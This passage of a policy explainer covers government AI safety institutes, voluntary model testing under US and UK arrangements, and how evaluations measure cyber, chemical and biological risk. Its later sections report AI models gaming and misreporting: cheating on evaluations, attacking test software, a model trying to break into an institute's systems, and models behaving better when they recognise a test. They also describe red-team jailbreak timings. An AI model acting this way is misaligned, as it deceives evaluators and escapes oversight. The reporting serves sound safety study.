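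Matching the scale of the leading AI companies would be expensive. To do so by 2026, a European laboratory would probably have needed 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. HSBC analysts estimated in 2024 that each would cost at least $60,000. At that price, the chips alone would cost $12 billion, about eight years of CERN's entire budget.

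A laboratory devoted to safety could be much cheaper, but unlike CERN, it would have to choose whether to train frontier models. If it did not, it would need access to the companies' models, as UK AISI does. If it did, it would become another frontier developer, with the same dangers to manage and probably the same pressure to keep up. A joint laboratory would make the race less intense only if it replaced the companies' most advanced work, which few governments or investors seem likely to accept soon.

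In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage supports the idea but considers its biggest obstacle to be the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that fits the incentives of companies and countries.

### The network of institutes

Institutes have meanwhile begun to cooperate without a shared laboratory. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as other bodies have, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

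Its members run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts about a text it had been given, and its performance in several languages. Small differences in how the teams set up their tests could change the scores. A second exercise tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. A third tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

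The exercises are useful mainly because they reveal these differences. If Britain and Japan test the same model and only one finds it dangerous, ministers need to know whether the disagreement comes from the model or the testing method. The network has also published key practices and open questions on measurement, according to NIST. But it has no laboratory of its own and cannot require a developer to hand over a model. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that no single coordinated global institution exists to research safer AI.

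### What governments spend

The US centre had about $15 million for 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, and the other $5 million was this year's half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to government computer systems. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) described the award, made in July 2024, as support for AI safety standards. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, warned in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* that one-time money could not replace steady appropriations. She and Obernolte had asked for another $10 million, which Congress did not provide. Once the loan runs out, the centre will have a third less money.

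Two bills would put the centre into law. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026, would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule keeps such bills below a funding ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and conceded that nobody yet knew how much money the centre needed.

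An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. Both measures also face the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

Britain had planned to give UK AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain its existing work, according to DSIT (2025). On 24 October 2026, two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in the programming language PHP, ministers announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement did not specify a period for either sum. If the government spread the £120 million over the three financial years from April 2027, UK AISI's budget would rise to £100 million a year.

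These budgets are tiny compared with the companies' budgets. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year, about $1.5 million an hour. The table uses an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| Annual budget | Amount | Equivalent in OpenAI's research spending, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, 2026 | $15 million | 10 hours |
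| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 13 hours |
| UK AISI, as planned for 2026/27 | £60 million (about $80 million) | 2.2 days |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | 2.7 days |
| UK AISI with the extra money spread over three years | £100 million (about $133 million) | 3.6 days |

The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because testing a model costs far less than developing one. A state laboratory can check OpenAI's work on a smaller budget than the company's, but it still needs enough money to hire specialists and run large experiments.

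Britain is closer to the proposal by Bengio and his colleagues than these figures suggest. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, says it has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. UK AISI's planned £240 million for the same period, plus the extra £120 million, comes to £360 million, or 18 per cent of the combined £1.96 billion. To bring the safety share to a third, UKRI would have to spend about £290 million of its AI money on safety. Some of its chosen subjects, such as explainable AI, might already count towards that.

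### Dependence on the companies

An institute that needs a developer's permission to test a model has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Beaumont writes that developers continue to work with UK AISI because its evaluations are rigorous and grounded in real risks. That is a fair claim, but it also means access depends partly on the companies finding the tests useful. If UK AISI published a damaging result just before a release, the developer could legally give it less time with the next model.

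Company money adds to the dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, and the government will give £100 million. If both sides deliver in full, two-thirds of the lab's resources will come from two companies that UK AISI examines. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. They also encourage researchers to build their methods around the companies' products, and those methods could be expensive to change when the credits run out.

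The conflict is milder than it looks, because the lab's main task is to use AI to detect and track biological threats, not to judge its donors' models. But Eastern Eye reported that the government had not yet given details of the lab's remit. If the remit later includes dangers created by AI models, the lab could end up studying its own suppliers' models. The government could reduce this risk by publishing the terms of the credits, keeping enough of its own money to switch suppliers, and leaving all judgements about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to UK AISI.

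Supporters' best answer to concerns about access is to give the institutes a legal right to it, like the one the European Commission has under the AI Act. Public research and compulsory testing would then reinforce each other. Without that right, an institute can still study open-weight models and develop methods, but its knowledge of the newest systems will depend on developers' goodwill.

### Pay and political control

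UK AISI has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, or roughly $193,000. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times as much, not counting salary. If the US centre paid everyone $1.5 million, it could employ ten people with its whole budget.

Governments still attract some excellent researchers. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, is the US centre's head of AI safety. Government jobs offer access to several companies' models and to classified information, and a chance to influence policy. This seems enough to recruit a small team, but it may not be enough to keep it together for long. Higher budgets would help, as would making the offices permanent, since few people would leave a secure job for an office that a minister can close.

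The state can also suppress its own researchers' findings. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments. In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into the president's office, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

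A statute would protect the centre better than an executive decision does, because a president could not abolish the centre alone. The AI Security and Innovation Act would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Neither change would guarantee that the centre publishes its findings, so a law would need to require publication, with exceptions for dangerous details. Grants to universities also help protect publication, since a minister cannot easily stop a university from publishing.

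### Research that makes AI more capable

Safety research can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They saw it as a way to teach goals that are hard to write down, but a later version helped turn language models into ChatGPT and made them much easier to sell. Tests can have a similar effect, because developers can train their models to score higher on a published benchmark.

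Defenders can reply that companies would probably have found the method anyway, and that models that follow instructions are safer in many ways. This is persuasive for that case but not for all research. A public funder can reduce the problem by favouring work with little commercial value, such as detecting deception or measuring dangerous abilities, and by keeping some test questions secret. Favouring such work also fits the economic argument, since companies are most likely to pay for commercially valuable research themselves.

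### Research in place of rules

Industry often welcomes public safety research. The trade association techUK asked the British government for more UK AISI funding, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the increase "a welcome win". OpenAI has asked American policymakers to increase funding for the US centre. Companies have good reasons to like an institute that finds their security flaws for free and cannot fine them. Britain's institute is the best funded of these, but no British law requires developers to let it test their models.

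OpenAI has also asked for mandatory rules, so a company's support for research does not show that it opposes regulation. Bengio and his colleagues presented research and regulation as complements, asking governments for both money and binding oversight. The greater danger is that ministers will announce a research budget and treat the problem as solved. One safeguard is to write the next step into law, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does by requiring a plan for permanent oversight.

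*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the main bottleneck is enforcement and political will, not a lack of research. It proposes an international treaty with "red lines", followed by a body that verifies compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. This is a strong objection to spending billions on a joint laboratory before agreeing on any limits. It is much weaker against institutes like UK AISI, because a treaty that banned models from copying themselves to other computers, for example, would need inspectors who could tell whether a model was able to do so.

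## The case for keeping cooperation with government voluntary

No British or American law requires developers to let the government test their models, but the leading companies allow it. The Trump administration, much of the industry and some legal scholars prefer this arrangement to a compulsory one. Most of them accept that officials should examine the most capable models. They object to a legal duty to submit models, and above all to giving officials the power to delay a release.

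### Tests too young to write into law

If a law makes a model's release depend on a test, someone has to decide which results count as failing. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), an essay in the George Washington Law Review, Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues doubted that lawmakers were ready for such decisions. They examined whether four popular proposals, disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, were technically and institutionally feasible. They argued that a rule can be a poor match for the harm it is meant to prevent, and that its goals can conflict. For instance, requiring developers to publish details of a model may make them more accountable but also help people who want to misuse it. Technical definitions in a law can also become outdated.

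The essay is a warning against regulating in a rush, and it does not conclude that governments should leave developers alone.

Immature tests favour voluntary review because many of their alarms may be false. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of every hundred new models are dangerous, and that a test detects 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 20 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag eight dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms will be false. If an alarm only starts a conversation between the tester and the developer, a false one takes up some staff time. If an alarm legally blocks release, 18 harmless models are held back to stop eight dangerous ones, and the two dangerous models that the test missed are released with apparent government approval.

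Blocking those releases could still be worthwhile if the eight dangerous models would do enough damage. The objection also applies only to laws that use a test score to decide whether a model can be released. A law that required developers to hand over their models for study would not write any test into statute, and it would give testers more models to improve their methods on.

### What developers tell a tester who cannot punish them

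Supporters of voluntary cooperation also expect developers to share more when they are not facing a regulator. Suppose Calder's engineers suspect that their filter fails when people write in a rare language. Under a voluntary agreement, they can tell government testers and ask for help. Under a licensing law, telling them could delay the release or become evidence that Calder knew about the fault, so its lawyers might advise the engineers to disclose only what the law requires.

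The US centre's record gives this argument some support. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by 21 May.

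Five major developers cooperated with the government without a legal duty to do so. It is unknown whether they shared more than they would have if required to, because the United States has never required access to models. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

An agency that tests models by voluntary agreement also cannot promise that other agencies will be as friendly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several leading AI companies. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. Congress could protect candid disclosure more firmly by requiring companies to give testers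 access to their models and limiting how enforcement agencies may use what the testers learn.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave voluntary review a formal structure on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of the order concerns the government's own computer systems. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

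Section 3 directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director. Because only cyber abilities count, a model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

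The agencies then design a voluntary framework with developers. Calder could ask the government whether its new model was covered. If it was, Calder could give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Calder and the government would choose these partners together.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often described them as a period before public release. If Calder planned to give the model to a group of banks on 1 June and to the public on 1 July, government access could begin on 2 May, 60 days before the public launch.

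The last part of Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot treat the section as a source of such powers, but Congress could still create them, and a separate clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so Calder could not rely on it to challenge an NSA determination in court.

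The White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models, because "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The concern about speech has some basis, since China's mandatory assessments mostly test what a model will output.

### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

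Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. According to AsiaOne's *Trump calls off AI executive order*, he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly told him that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary framework might later become compulsory.

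The leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* shows that the review in the shelved draft was already voluntary and that the draft contained the same clause against licensing as the signed order. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* incorrectly describes the draft as a mandatory 90-day review. The signed order's only substantive change was to cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. Some companies had wanted 14, according to Gold and Holmes.

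The length of the period affects the testers as well as the companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months. If they kept up that pace and every review took the full period, the testers' average workload would be:

| Period | Origin | Models under review at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Preference of some companies | About 1 |
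| 30 days | Signed order | 2 |
| 90 days | Shelved draft | 6 |

A short testing period keeps the queue manageable but limits what testers can find. At UK AISI's pace, 14 days would cover a round of automated tests and leave little or no time for specialists to follow up on worrying results.

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the draft in *AI Governance by Phone Call* but accepted that taking part delays a developer's model release. If American companies were 180 days ahead of Chinese ones, a 30-day delay would use up a sixth of their lead and a 90-day delay half of it. The delays would not add up from one model to the next, though, because Calder could develop its next model while officials tested the current one.

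The Next Web also reports the industry's complaint that Chinese developers face no equivalent requirements. This is only partly true, because China requires security assessments for most public chatbots. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, called testing the most capable models a "reasonable idea" but warned that it could greatly harm innovation and speed. Competition is a strong argument against a review with no time limit, but a much weaker one against a 30-day review.

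Sacks's fear that voluntary review would become compulsory also had some basis. Shortly before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein agree that a voluntary programme could become a template for a mandatory one. But they argue that if the framework had been abandoned, officials would still have gained access to the companies through private arrangements, on terms that changed from case to case, and that a government without an orderly process would probably improvise harsher rules after a serious attack.

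### Small developers and an unpublished framework

Supporters of voluntary cooperation also worry that fixed rules protect large companies from competition. A law that costs $5 million a year to comply with would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would work as a "moat" around their businesses. Several American bills exempt small developers, but the exemptions help only until those developers grow.

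The administration's voluntary framework has given large companies a different advantage. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it.

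Officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely missed the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for publication. A small developer cannot sensibly decide whether to volunteer for a review without reading the terms.

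The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy had filed a freedom of information request and gone to court to obtain it. The government responded with 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The White House does not appear to have published the full document since.

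Officials have good reasons to keep parts of the testing process secret. Published cyber benchmarks could show attackers which techniques work, and developers could train their models to do badly on the tests to avoid being covered. But these reasons do not extend to how a developer applies, how long a review takes or how the government protects a company's secrets, so officials could publish those terms and keep the test questions classified.

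The secret framework may contain little that is new. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported before the briefing that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

### The NSA as author and judge

Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu calls this "a concentration of authority with no outside validation", because no outside body with the relevant expertise could catch an error.

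Suppose the benchmark consists mainly of puzzles in which a model searches a single program for flaws. A model might do badly on these but be very good at moving through a company's network after a break-in. If the people who chose the puzzles also run the tests, they may never notice that the benchmark misses this skill.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already do AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies involved and have secure buildings. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take more time and money but considers this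 manageable.

Liu also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. A regional water company could then see whether it qualified for early access to a model that finds flaws in its software. Without published criteria, officials could favour some companies over others, a risk that Frazier and Rozenshtein also raise.

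The proposal for published criteria is easier to accept, because it would cost little and need not reveal any attack methods. The research centres would not rely on developers' money, but they would be less independent than they first appear because they rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

Defenders of the order can reply that the NSA's director must consult other officials, and that a mistaken designation does little harm when review is voluntary. Calder could decline to take part if the NSA wrongly decided that its model was covered. But Calder would have little reason to offer a dangerous model for review if the NSA wrongly decided that it was not covered, and the public would bear the risk.

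### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump added a second voluntary arrangement by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The accord relies on the companies' own controls instead of government tests. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Microsoft, which agreed in May to let the US centre test its models, did not sign.

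The companies promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls would monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team would verify that the controls worked and repair any faults.
3. An outside auditor would assess the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors would review the audit reports and enforce any remedies.

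If one of Calder's agents broke out of its test environment, for example, the first layer should detect the escape and the internal team should find out why the barrier failed. The auditor would later check the repair, and the board committee could insist on further changes.

Trump called the approach "tremendous self-policing" and the Accord "morally binding". The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and its value depends heavily on whether companies keep their promises. Ferguson and Trump both say that the government will still strictly enforce existing laws against bad conduct, and Baker Botts reports that a new federal task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

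The White House has begun to follow up on the Accord. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance.

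The government is therefore tracking the companies' progress, while the companies and the auditors they hire do the detailed monitoring. CNA reports no penalty for missing a date and no commitment to publish the audits. An auditor hired on 31 December would have only a month for the first review before the board committee met, which is probably enough to confirm that the controls exist but not to test them thoroughly.

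Like the US agencies' practices for control incidents, the Accord may still acquire some legal force. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), such commitments can over time shape what people expect even of companies that never signed. If a court later judged companies that hadn't signed by the Accord, a small developer could have to meet a standard that six of the industry's largest companies agreed with the White House.

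## Do the tests measure the risks that regulators care about?

People disagree about who should test AI models and whether a bad result should stop a release, but most agree that tests give some information about how dangerous a model is. How much information they give depends on how testers design them.

### Building an evaluation

Suppose officials worry that someone with little technical skill could use Calder's new model to shut down a hospital's computers. To break this worry into parts that testers can measure, UK AISI first maps the path from the model to the harm. An attacker has to get into the network, find the important machines, take control of them and disable them. For each step, the testers ask what currently stops an unskilled person, because the model adds danger only where it removes an obstacle.

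The testers then write tasks for every step. UK AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one area does not rule out danger in another. If the imagined attacker is a beginner, the prompts should look like a beginner's. The institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations. The testers also need a baseline, such as how far people get without the model.

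To find the model's best performance, testers try different instructions, give it software tools, train it further on similar tasks and ask the developer for a version without safeguards. They practise on one set of tasks and measure on another, because practising on the real test would inflate the score. UK AISI admits that it is far from showing what a determined attacker could get a model to do.

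Testers examine the safeguards separately, on the version that customers will use, because a model that can plan the hospital attack may still have filters that stop customers from getting the plan.

Finally, someone has to set a threshold, meaning the test result that should trigger action. In late 2024, UK AISI said its long-term ambition was to fix thresholds before testing, link each to a particular set of tests and write down its methods in advance, so that a tight release schedule does not affect them. President Trump's June 2026 order nevertheless directs officials to set a threshold for cyber abilities.

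### What 600 chemistry questions measure

Question sets are the cheapest kind of evaluation. In October 2026 the US centre and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released one called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it contains 600 chemistry questions selected by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge. Older tests consist mostly of requests for something plainly harmful, whereas DualChem's questions are about procedures that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 models on it. They were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best was about 67 per cent accurate.

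With 600 questions, a score of 67 per cent has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the test can easily separate the best models from the average ones. What the difference means for a novice is much less clear. If a procedure has ten steps and a model gets each step right 67 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right in fewer than 2 per cent of attempts. A user who notices mistakes and asks again could do far better, but the score does not measure whether novices notice them.

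Scale also found that models often recognised that a question had a possible harmful use and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A regulator could act on these findings without knowing how much the answers help a criminal, but it would still have to decide how many legitimate chemists a cautious model may refuse to help.

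### A simulated attack on a company

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a more realistic test. The institute built an imitation corporate network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

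The average number of steps is useful because a model that stops at step 31 is much more capable than one that stops at step 3, although both have failed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones for the same reason.

The simulated company had no security staff trying to stop the attack, and the model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need active defenders. Such tests cost more to build, and two laboratories could give the same model different scores because one had hired better defenders.

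The results also depend on how many tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) testers let the model use. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who allowed more might get better results.

### Three successes in ten attempts

In May 2026 UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in three. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos is twice as dangerous as the older one, or that GPT-5.5 exactly matches the older one.

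The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges of true success rates reasonably compatible with each result. The intervals are calculated on the assumption that the attempts are independent.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 per cent | 0 to 31 per cent |
| 3 of 10 | 30 per cent | 7 to 65 per cent |
| 6 of 10 | 60 per cent | 26 to 88 per cent |
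| 30 of 100 | 30 per cent | 21 to 40 per cent |
| 60 of 100 | 60 per cent | 50 to 70 per cent |

One version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of 10 attempts and the other in six of 10. Randomly shuffling the nine successes among all 20 attempts would produce a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent.

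Other evidence makes an improvement more likely. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that some people judged the model by tests of its weaker, early version. A regulator would have to make sure it had tested the version on sale.

A single success is enough to prove that a model can complete an attack under the test conditions. The exact success rate may also matter little if an attacker can keep trying. With five attempts, a model with a 30 per cent success rate would succeed at least once about 83 per cent of the time, and one with a 60 per cent rate about 99 per cent of the time. But a regulator cannot conclude from ten failures that a model is incapable of the attack, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail every attempt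 in about one out of 18 ten-attempt tests.

### A trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial with people comes closest to measuring uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience. The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters turned off. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

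Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the group without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

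If a law banned models that doubled a novice's chance of success, this trial, the largest of its kind, could not settle whether the models it tested should pass. Its results are compatible with the models slightly hindering novices and with the models more than doubling their chances.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 640 people to reliably detect a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. It would also take time. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the eight-week trial ended, and developers had released newer models by then.

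The trial still provides evidence missing from question sets. Leading models outscore experts on written biology tests, yet they helped these novices only modestly. The models often suggested the wrong materials for one task, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A regulator who relied on written tests would probably have overestimated how much these models helped beginners. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since people more skilled at using AI, or newer models, might do better. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a novice outside the trial would have to obtain.

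### How long the safeguards last

Red teams test safeguards by trying to get past them and recording how long it takes. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

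Xander Davies, who leads the red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to defeat, compared with ten minutes for other kinds of harmful content. More capable models were barely better protected, which suggests that resistance depends mainly on how much work a developer puts into safeguards. In 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

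These figures are good for comparing safeguards tested by the same team in the same period, but less useful for measuring public protection. A safeguard that takes experts six hours to break may stop a bored teenager but would hardly delay a criminal organisation. Once one person has found a general method, others can copy it in minutes.

A law that required safeguards to withstand ten expert hours would have to define "expert". Red teams improve with practice, so an unchanged filter could pass one year and fail the next. UK AISI has developed an automated search for jailbreaks, which might replace expert hours with computing time.

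### Tests that are badly defined or too easy

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About half tried to measure broad qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without clearly defining them. Only 16 per cent used statistical methods to compare models. Most of the benchmarks were academic, and UK AISI avoids part of the problem by mapping threats first. But a government that adopted a benchmark because it was popular would inherit these weaknesses.

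Tests can also become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks on dangerous biological knowledge no longer reveal differences between models, and that the useful information now comes from a smaller group of difficult tasks. An average over the whole test could hide an important change. If models already answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and a new model doubles the score on the other 20 from five to ten, the total rises only from 85 to 90.

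Measures of time horizon have the same problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. UK AISI's set of cyber tasks contains only six that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a time horizon. The non-profit METR, which measures time horizons for software work, warned in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours were unreliable.

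This kind of ceiling would cause problems for a regulator. If a law set a limit at a time horizon of 40 hours, today's tests could not show whether a model's horizon was 20 hours or 60.

### Leaked answers and cheating

Scale keeps DualChem's questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Agents with internet access may also look up the answers during the test. In the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents read the benchmark's published code and learned from it how to derive the correct answers.

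UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal. Every model in the study tried to cheat at least occasionally. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched for published solutions, and others attacked the software running the test. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

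A model that cheats successfully on a test looks better at the intended task than it is. UK AISI checks test records by hand before it publishes a result, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its figures. NIST reports that the US centre has built a tool to search its past test records for cheating. A mandatory review with a 30-day limit would have to allow time for these checks.

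Faulty tasks encourage models to look for solutions outside the permitted routes. UK AISI accidentally gave one model a task that had no solution, and the model tried unsuccessfully to get into the institute's testing systems by running code on an outside service. The task was useless as a measure of hacking skill, but it showed how persistently the model would pursue a goal when the permitted routes were closed.

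### Models that recognise a test

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes whether a model can do something harmful from whether it will when it has the opportunity. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for the second question, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

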